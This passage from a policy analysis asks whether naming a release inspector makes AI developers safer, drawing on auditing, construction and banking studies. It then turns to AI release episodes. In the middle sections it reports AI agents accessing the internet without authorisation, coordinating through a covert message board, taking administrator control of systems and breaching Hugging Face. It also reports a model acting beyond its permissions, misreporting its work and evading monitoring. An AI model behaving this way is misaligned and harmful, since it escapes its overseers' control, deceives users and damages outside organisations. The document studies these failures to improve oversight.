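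Legislation would remove the first-mover problem only among the companies it covers. The main duties in New York's amended law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the December version based its threshold on spending on computing. City & State points out that many AI companies raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues. If New York required inspectors under the revenue threshold, a well-funded newcomer with little revenue could legally release a model as dangerous as one that an established company had to hold back. A threshold based on what a model can do, or on the computing used to train it, would put both companies under the same rule.

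## What other industries show about naming a responsible person

Rules like New York's deleted clause are based on the idea that a company behaves differently once a particular person is responsible. Auditing, construction and banking have required such people for long enough to test this. The studies in this section measure outcomes such as deaths, losses and pollution, unlike the survey of Boeing's authorised employees or the British banks' answers about the Senior Managers regime. The evidence mostly suggests that naming someone changes little by itself and that the person's standing and independence matter more, but researchers have found it hard to separate the effect of one person from other changes at the same time.

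### Naming alone: auditors who sign their reports

An engagement partner leads an accounting firm's audit of a company's accounts. Rules requiring the partner's name to be published come close to testing the effect of naming alone, because the partner already has the duty and the authority, and the rules only make the name public.

British law has required audit partners to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and also with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. They found that both the quality and the price of British audits generally rose.

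Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts, such as the size of its discretionary accruals. Accruals record income and costs at a different time from the cash payments, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model cannot explain from the company's circumstances. A large figure may mean that managers are manipulating profits and that the auditor has let them. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a sample of 2,104, this measure fell by 0.041 more at British companies than at the comparison companies. The main weakness of this evidence is that the rule took effect during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be strict and may not have affected every country equally.

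The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, considered a similar rule in 2009 but eventually adopted a weaker one. Accounting firms told the board that a personal signature would expose partners to more lawsuits and misrepresent a team effort as one person's work. Under the compromise, the partner still signs only the firm's name, and the firm identifies the partner on a separate form up to 35 days later. The rule has applied to audit reports issued since 31 January 2017.

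Cunningham and colleagues, who included Li from the British study, began by comparing American companies in the first five months of the new rule with the same companies a year earlier. Audit fees rose, while accruals and a score that predicts misstatements fell. But auditors also seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on companies' internal controls.

They then compared companies newly covered by the rule with two groups that it should not have affected. The first was large companies that had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The second was companies that had received their audit reports in the seven months before the rule began. On eight of nine measures of quality, the newly covered companies did not change significantly more than either group. The exception was that they became quicker to report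 bad news in their earnings. Their fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already introduced their partner, but did not rise significantly relative to those that had received their audit reports earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how large an effect their study might have been too small to detect. When they compared accruals with those at companies that had already introduced their audit partner, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the favourable end of that range is less than half the British estimate. The study's main weakness is that it covers only the first year of the rule, while errors in company accounts take more than two years on average to be discovered.

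By contrast, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the same first year. But they compared each company only with its own earlier results. Cunningham and colleagues also found some apparent improvement that way, and most of it disappeared once they added comparison groups.

*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* (Blay et al., 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands required partners to sign the report itself. It compared Dutch audits under the requirement with earlier ones and with British audits from a period when Britain was not introducing signatures. The result doesn't fit either of the two obvious explanations for the difference between Britain and America. Investor groups argued that signing a report makes partners feel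 responsible in a way that a form filed weeks later does not, but Dutch partners signed the report too. Accounting firms argued that American partners were already accountable enough because they faced lawsuits, inspections and personal penalties, but the Dutch legal and accounting system was similar to Britain's.

Some other evidence supports the British result. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts in Britain were better informed after the change, partly because audits had improved. But in the United States, early research found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

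An AI developer that only printed its inspector's name on the system card would therefore be relying on an effect that researchers found in one of these three countries. The effect might be larger in AI if the accounting firms were right that American partners were already under enough pressure that more would not help. No professional body licenses AI inspectors, and courts have hardly begun to consider their work, so being named publicly would add more pressure for them than it did for the partners.

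Publicity can also have drawbacks. Accounting firms warned that named partners would order unnecessary checks to protect themselves, and an AI inspector might delay sound releases for the same reason. Deng, Kim and Ye, in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, suggest another problem. In their mathematical model, other employers learn from disclosure which partners are good. An accounting firm may then assign partners to less suitable clients to slow their careers, which lowers audit quality. This is only a theory, but AI developers also compete for talented staff and might keep their best evaluator out of a public post.

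### Naming with authority: the person who inspects the trench

The walls of a trench can collapse and bury the people working in it. OSHA's 1989 excavation rule requires a competent person to inspect excavations daily. The rule both assigns responsibility to a particular person and gives that person power to act, because a competent person must have the authority to correct hazards.

*Impact of the OSHA Trench and Excavation Standard on Fatal Injury* (Suruda, Whitaker and colleagues, 2002) used OSHA's investigation reports to count 522 deaths from trench collapses in construction between 1984 and 1995, in the 47 states with usable data. The yearly death rate fell from 13.5 per million construction workers in 1984–89 to 6.8 in 1990–95, after the standard took effect.

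Deaths from trench collapses fell by 66%, from 67 in 1984 to 23 in 1995, while construction deaths from other causes fell by 27%. If trench deaths had also fallen by 27%, about 49 people would have died in collapses in 1995 instead of 23.

The competent person should not get all the credit for this improvement. OSHA had started a special programme of trench inspections in September 1985, more than four years before the new rule took effect. The rule also replaced an older standard that Suruda and colleagues call ambiguous. They attribute the improvement to the inspections and the revised rule together, and do not examine what the competent person contributed. Comparing trenches with the rest of construction cannot separate these causes either, because the programme and the rule both applied only to excavation work.

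Small firms offer a rough test of whether routine inspections explain the fall in deaths, because OSHA does not routinely inspect construction firms with fewer than 11 workers. The death rate fell by 53% in firms with one to four workers, so routine inspections are probably not the full explanation. But it fell by only 11% in firms with 10 to 19 workers and by 67% in firms with 100 or more. All these firms had to follow the same rule, so something besides the rule must have affected how well it worked. Larger firms may have found it easier to spare someone who knew the job.

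Union members died in trench collapses at about half the rate of other construction workers. They may have felt freer to refuse dangerous work, which would support protecting AI inspectors from retaliation. However, union members also tended to work for larger firms, and Suruda and colleagues could not separate the effect of union membership from that of firm size.

Other construction rules have weaker records. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* summarises two systematic reviews of efforts to prevent construction injuries. The earlier review covered research up to June 2006 and included three studies of legislation, none of which found a fall in injuries. The later review covered 17 studies up to April 2017 and found that regulation had no consistent effect, either in the following year or over a longer period. The trench rule may therefore be unusually successful.

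Mining provides a little evidence on the power to stop work. A federal mine inspector can close all or part of a mine when danger is imminent, whereas an OSHA inspector needs a court order to close a workplace. Suruda and colleagues note that the death rate in coal mines halved after Congress passed a new safety law in 1969. But the death rate in trenches also halved, even though the inspectors there lacked this power, and the mining law changed much more than who could stop work. Both groups were also government inspectors, so their record does not show what happens when an employee can halt the employer's own work, which is the power an AI inspector would have.

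### Standing inside the company: risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer has to restrain colleagues who may earn larger bonuses by taking more risk. An inspector at an AI developer would similarly have to restrain the people who want to launch a model.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored the strength of each group's risk management every year. The score reflected whether the group had a risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

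They then looked at how badly each bank's shares did on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average loss on those days was 4.7%. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the loss was 5.4% smaller when they compared different banks and 13.2% smaller when they compared each bank with itself over time. The larger estimate implies that the average loss would fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful but modest reduction.

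The score measures a risk officer's standing much better than it measures whether a bank has one. Only 40% of the banks had a risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from reckless ones. The officers' standing still varied widely, and over the whole period they were among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on bad days during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Keys and colleagues, who found that borrowers defaulted less often when the mortgage lender's risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

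#### Did the officer make the bank safer?

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the officer would get credit for caution the bank already had. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this. Banks whose shares fell most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that even a bad experience doesn't much change a bank's attitude to risk.

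The bias could also make strong risk officers look less effective than they are, because a bank that plans to take more risk has good reason to hire a strong officer first. Comparing each bank with its own past removes the influence of any attitude to risk that stays the same, but not of one that changes. After further statistical tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result, but admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

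A law that requires banks to appoint a risk officer reduces this problem, because the banks do not choose whether to have one. Rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk officer by 2015. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared four banks that had to create the post with 19 that already had one. Its main measure of risk was the day-to-day variation in a bank's share price.

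Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law passed, but it fell further at the banks that already had a risk officer than at the four that appointed one. After adjusting for other differences, Balasubramanyan and colleagues estimated that the appointments had increased risk by 23% of the typical bank's level. This effect disappeared when they left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, and four banks are too few to support a firm conclusion. They also compared 14 banks that had to create a board risk committee with 38 that already had one, and found no significant effect on the same measure of risk.

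These results are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a risk officer if an executive's title contained the word "risk". They could not tell whether this person had the expertise the rules required or reported directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A bank that appointed a figurehead counted the same as one that appointed somebody powerful. Requiring a company to create the post may do little, even if a powerful person in it would do a lot.

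#### When the appointment makes things worse

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers helped make banks more reckless. Many banks appointed one around the turn of the century, and their holdings of new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, then rose sharply. Pernell and colleagues suggest that the new officers wanted to maximise profit for the amount of risk taken, and saw derivatives as a way to do it. According to the American Sociological Association, Pernell added that the appointments may have encouraged other managers to be less careful.

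That comparison is probably too harsh, because a bank planning to trade more derivatives might well hire a risk officer in preparation. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management. Even so, both proposed mechanisms could operate at an AI developer. An inspector might come to see the job as finding a way to launch each model, and product teams might check less themselves because they expect the inspector to find any fault.

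An invented example shows how much the second mechanism could matter. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 10% of the models a company plans to release are faulty and that its inspector stops 34% of those. The share of planned releases that go out with a fault falls from 10% to 6.6%. But if the product teams relax and 15% of their models are faulty, the share rises to 9.9%. The company then gains almost nothing from the inspector, even though the inspector stops more faulty models than before.

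People with the same title may also understand their job differently. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that some banks' risk departments wanted to influence business decisions, while others wanted to make risk a formal part of how the bank measured performance. Either approach can be sensible, but the board needs to know which one it has, which is another reason to put an inspector's duties in writing.

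Whom the officer reports to may matter too. According to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference. This result faces the same objection as those on standing, since a board that takes risk seriously is more likely to want reports from the risk officer.

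### Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

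Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories and assigned each an auditor at random, instead of letting the factories choose. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. Later in the experiment, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories carried on as before.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution. The factories that changed systems were chosen at random, so the result cannot be due to cleaner factories choosing stricter auditors, which is a great advantage over the studies of banks.

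The experiment tested several changes at once, so it shows that the whole package worked, but not whether the central fund would have worked without the repeat measurements. An AI developer that let a common fund pay its inspector, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for outside supervisors, would be copying only part of the package. If nobody checked the inspector's work, the inspector might still find it easier to agree with the company.

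The rules on auditors' signatures did not address this problem, because the company under audit still paid the accounting firm. That may be one reason naming the partner had so little effect in the Netherlands and the United States. Publishing a partner's name gives the partner more to lose from a bad audit, but the firm can still lose a client if the audit is strict.

### What carries over to AI releases

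None of these studies measured the effects of inspecting AI models. Their most useful lesson for AI developers is that they should worry more about the inspector's pay, reporting line and ability to act than about publishing a name. Risk officers were weakened by problems that are not specific to banking, such as holding a title without power and working with colleagues who had large bonuses.

The size of the effects in these industries does not carry over to AI. A person inspecting a trench can measure the slope of its walls, and a technician in Gujarat could take a second reading from the same chimney. Accountants have detailed rules to apply, even if they sometimes disagree about them. AI inspectors have no agreed standard, so even an honest one can easily reach the wrong conclusion, and independence may therefore help less.

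It would also be hard to measure an AI inspector's effect in the same way. Suppose researchers want to compare releases that an inspector has examined with releases that nobody has examined. Let *p* be the share of bad outcomes without the inspector and *q* the share with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, they need roughly this many cases in each group:

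7.85 × [*p* × (1 − *p*) + *q* × (1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The table applies this formula to three outcomes. The percentages are again illustrative.

| Outcome | Without the reform | With the reform | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release has a fault | 10% | 6.6% | About 1,030 |
| Release causes severe harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |
| A second team cannot confirm a test report | 20% | 10% | About 200 |

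If five developers each made 20 releases a year, it would take about 20 years to collect enough releases to detect the change in faults, even if every fault were eventually discovered. Halving the risk of severe harm would be extremely valuable, but the change would be impossible to detect in practice. Suruda and colleagues had hundreds of deaths to count, and nobody should want AI developers to produce comparable data. A few years without a disaster would be almost no evidence that inspectors work.

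Studying test reports is much more practical. A developer could copy the repeat measurements from Gujarat by asking a second team to redo a random sample of the tests behind each release, without seeing the original results. It could then check whether reports become more accurate when the inspector has a protected salary or answers to the board. A single release can involve many tests, so the developer might collect 200 in each group within a year or two. It would need somewhat more than 200, because tests of the same model tend to have the same errors.

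The developer should also avoid introducing every reform at once. If it appoints an inspector, buys better tests and slows its launches together, it won't be able to separate their effects, which was also the problem with the trench study. It could create a comparison group by changing the inspector's reporting line for some product teams a few months before the others. It should choose the first teams at random, because the most careful ones would probably volunteer.

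## What AI release decisions from 2023 to 2026 show

AI developers have held back or limited several of their own models, sometimes at considerable cost, but the published accounts do not attribute any of these decisions to a designated inspector. Other releases and tests went ahead despite objections from staff or partners. In the table, "unknown" marks points that the published accounts do not settle.

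| Episode | Who raised the concern? | What power did they have? | Who decided? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI, reportedly | Unknown | Microsoft, reportedly | Nothing; the test went ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, reportedly | None reported | OpenAI's leaders set the date | Nothing before launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic; person unknown | Only selected partners got access |
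| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, June and July 2026 | Staff who responded to security alerts | Could take systems offline | On-call staff advised continuing in June; who approved the July restart is unknown | Tests resumed after repairs |
| OpenAI's training halt, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI; person unknown | Training stopped for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Unknown | OpenAI; person unknown | OpenAI shelved the model |
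| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Chief executive announced it | Early training moved back six weeks |

### Releases that went ahead

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review systems before release. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in a report covering the test.

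If the New Yorker's account is right, the board had a suitable role, but Microsoft could release the model to users without the board's approval. An inspector at OpenAI would have had the same problem. A developer that shares a model with a partner would need a contract forbidding the partner from releasing it without the inspector's signature, and preferably a technical barrier as well.

OpenAI set the launch date for GPT-4o in 2024 before it had the safety test results. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, but testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. One anonymous source told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that OpenAI had sent out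 invitations to the launch party before testing began.

Windows Central reported that OpenAI's spokesperson agreed the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. The employees who complained also expected the model to pass. An inspector who insisted on three weeks of testing might therefore have delayed the launch by two weeks and then approved the same model. The delay would still have been useful if it had produced evidence to support the staff's expectation, but it probably would not have prevented any harm.

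Another company representative told the Post that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. Before OpenAI released a later model, o3, Windows Central reported speculation that testers would again have less than a week. An inspector with a written duty could at least have said whether OpenAI had carried out the promised rethink.

Outsiders have also disagreed with OpenAI about what its framework requires. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in that case (Fortune, 2026). An inspector's signed statement would have shown whether anyone had interpreted the rule before the release or only after the criticism, though it would not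 have proved either side right.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of selected partners, to use for defence. This is the clearest case of a company limiting a model beyond what its own policy required. Anthropic's system card explains that the company restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A footnote states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

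Under the policy's procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer had made the final determination on how the model affected the company's latest Risk Report, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also judged that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. An inspector who could refuse a release only for breaking the policy would have had no grounds to refuse this one.

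This decision is evidence that executives can be more cautious than their rules require. It is also a reason to let an inspector refuse a release on professional judgement, because the policy did not cover the danger that worried Anthropic most. The company's account mentions no earlier plan for a general release, so outsiders cannot tell whether somebody's objection changed the outcome.

Anthropic also delayed widespread internal use of an early version of the model for 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment, in case the model damaged the company's systems. This was the first time it had run such a check, and the model passed. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on monitoring the model's reasoning. An inspector with one day probably would not have found problems that took the company's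 own specialists much longer to find.

Anthropic's caution about access did not guarantee that it followed its procedures. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an outside critique, argues that the company failed to publish an analysis of the model's risks when its policy required it. An inspector with a checklist could easily have caught a missed deadline, whereas deciding to limit access took judgement.

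In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to trusted partners. This arrangement is much like the conditional approval an inspector might sign, and Anthropic adopted it without a designated pre-release inspector.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed between May and July

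The attack on Hugging Face is a better test of the case for inspectors because several people at OpenAI noticed warning signs beforehand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lets readers trace who knew what.

By 26 May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs had accessed the internet without authorization and begun using an internal service as an improvised message board to leave notes for one another. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's account of these weeks does not mention any decision that followed.

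On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' activity overwhelmed the service a week later. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise why communication between agents mattered. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

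By 8 July agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's first observation. OpenAI began to investigate after another alert on 19 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

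OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. California's attorney general alleges something similar in his lawsuit. According to CBS News, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

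### Would an inspector have acted sooner?

An inspector would have helped most by connecting the reports. The team in May and the responders in June both found the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July failure did not know it existed. If OpenAI had told its staff to send every report of unexplained agent behaviour to one named person, that person would have received two reports of the same board by the end of June and would have had a duty to ask what it was for.

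The restart of the tests on 7 July was the best opportunity for an inspector to impose a hold. OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had taken over an internal system. An inspector could have kept the tests paused until someone explained how the agents had cooperated and showed that they could no longer do so. Repairing the flaw would not have met that condition.

There are also good reasons to doubt that an inspector would have prevented the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an inspector who checked only releases would have had no reason to examine it. Even the notice suggested earlier, which starts the duty before staff use a model for real work, might not cover a training run in May.

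The warning signs were also harder to interpret then than they are now. OpenAI runs these tests with some safeguards off to measure how well a model can hack, so a hacking alert during one could easily seem normal. The on-call staff in June investigated the alert and still advised continuing. The leaders in July knew agents had taken over a system, and they had the power to keep it offline. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. An inspector with the same information might have approved the restart too, and people who know the outcome will tend to judge that decision harshly.

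Invented figures help to separate these arguments. Suppose the inspector's duty covered training and internal tests. At each opportunity, the inspector has some chance of hearing about the problem, of understanding it, and of stopping the work without an override:

| Opportunity | Hears of it | Understands it | Stops the work | Chance of stopping the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
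| 27 June | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 5 to 7 July | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

If the three chances are independent, the inspector stops the agents in about 45% of cases. If an inspector who misunderstands the problem in July would also have misunderstood it earlier, the figure falls to about 40%. Most of the benefit comes from the restart decision, because by then the evidence was hard to miss. If the inspector's duty covered only releases, the figures in the first column would be close to zero.

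A designated inspector with a broad duty would therefore plausibly have acted before the attack, though probably in July rather than May. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that the record should include earlier ones, such as which incidents staff classed as minor.

OpenAI's remedy includes some of what *Gerosa* requires. The company promised to define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate a system or approve its return. If it assigns these powers only to teams, the on-call employee who receives the next alert may again be unsure whether the decision is theirs.

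### The holds of autumn 2026

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. In August it announced that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI also paused its frontier reinforcement learning that month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

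IT之家 reported that a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) instead links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Both incidents may have contributed.

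OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That is a weak condition for ending a hold, because nobody else can check the company's confidence. In October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the stronger defences it had in place when it resumed. This gave outsiders a description to assess, but only after OpenAI had decided to resume training.

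The company has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this technical control and distinguish it from institutional control, which requires an identifiable person with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use the technical control. The ability to stop the output would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff decided there was no need to stop.

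#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The model was due out in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that relayed Jain's Wall Street Journal interview, the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. But it was less "lazy", and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist through obstacles.

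Researchers raised concerns, and the company compared the model with a standard and did not release it to customers. This looks very much like a successful inspection, but it is unclear what part Jain played in the decision or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. By late September OpenAI was under pressure from senators and the press, and its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, so management might have shelved a badly behaved model that month no matter who had examined it.

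OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. To show what the delay achieved, OpenAI would need to compare the two models on the same tests of scope and honesty. GPT-6.2 was found to be better at evading some kinds of monitoring, which shows that a successor can be worse in some ways even if it improves on the faults that caused a hold.

#### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the six-week delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. The company will use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using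 a newly trained model for research on future ones.

An inspector could hardly have ordered this delay, because there was no faulty model to refuse. Unlike an inspector, the chief executive can move staff between projects and change the whole company's calendar. But a six-week delay ends on schedule, whether or not the work has succeeded. The 14-day rule would be more useful if someone had to examine the model during that time and could extend the wait.

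Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios that some unreleased models may never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company does not remove its risks.

### Telling an inspector's effect from management's caution

The release decisions that become public are not a representative sample. Companies announce holds that make them look careful, and journalists look for releases that seem careless. Neither is likely to report a release that an employee questioned and a manager approved in private. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest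 AI model*.

Developers also have reasons to publicise their restraint. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, OpenAI has argued for common safety standards by citing its own decision to pause. It said it lost ground to competitors and did not know whether they were taking similar care. OpenAI may well have lost ground, but its argument would be weaker if it said the pause was unavoidable, so its account is not neutral evidence of how cautious its managers are.

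Official investigators can also struggle to get a full list of incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California, in its complaint, alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without the full list, nobody can work out how often a warning led to action.

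Even a full list of holds would not show an inspector's effect. The question is what management would have done without the inspector, and the decision owner could help to answer it by writing down their intended decision before reading the inspector's findings. The possible combinations include these:

| Decision owner's first intention | Inspector's finding | Final decision | What an outsider could infer |
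|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Approve | Release | No visible effect |
| Release | Refuse | Hold | The inspector probably changed the decision |
| Release | Refuse | Release | Somebody overrode the inspector |
| Hold | Refuse | Hold | Management would probably have held the model anyway |
| Hold | Approve | Hold | Management was more cautious than the inspector |

GPT-6.1 Astra could belong in the second or fourth row. Mythos Preview is closest to the last row, since Anthropic limited the model even though its formal risk assessment did not require it to. GPT-4o might have belonged in the third row if anyone had had the power to refuse. The difference between the second and fourth rows is worth recording because the two look the same in a press release.

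Suppose a company plans 20 releases in a year and holds three. If its decision owner had already intended to hold two of them, the inspector changed at most one decision, and saying that inspection stopped three dangerous models would exaggerate its benefit. To show the inspector's full effect, the record would have to cover all 20 releases, including those approved with conditions, because an inspector who persuades a company to restrict access to a model may do as much good as one who delays its release.

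The decision owner could manipulate the first entry by always writing "hold" to seem cautious or always writing "release" to make the inspector look more effective. An auditor could compare the entry with evidence that is harder to fake, such as the launch calendar, advertising bookings and orders for computing power. The party invitations for GPT-4o, for example, were good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended before the tests began.

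The company should also give each entry to an outsider on the day it is made. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log a challenge after the fact, so that the record shows dissent was heard but not that it could have changed anything. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could keep the entries sealed until after the release. For the parts that must stay secret, Anthropic used a helpful procedure in its risk update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal team and promised to show it to some external reviewers, asking both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

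This record would still miss how the prospect of an inspection changes product teams' work. If teams expect a strict inspection, they may fix faults before the decision owner writes anything down, and the inspector will seem to have done nothing. Teams could also check less because they expect the inspector to find everything. A company could look for both effects by running the same tests on an early version of each model and recording how many faults the team had fixed by the day the inspection began.
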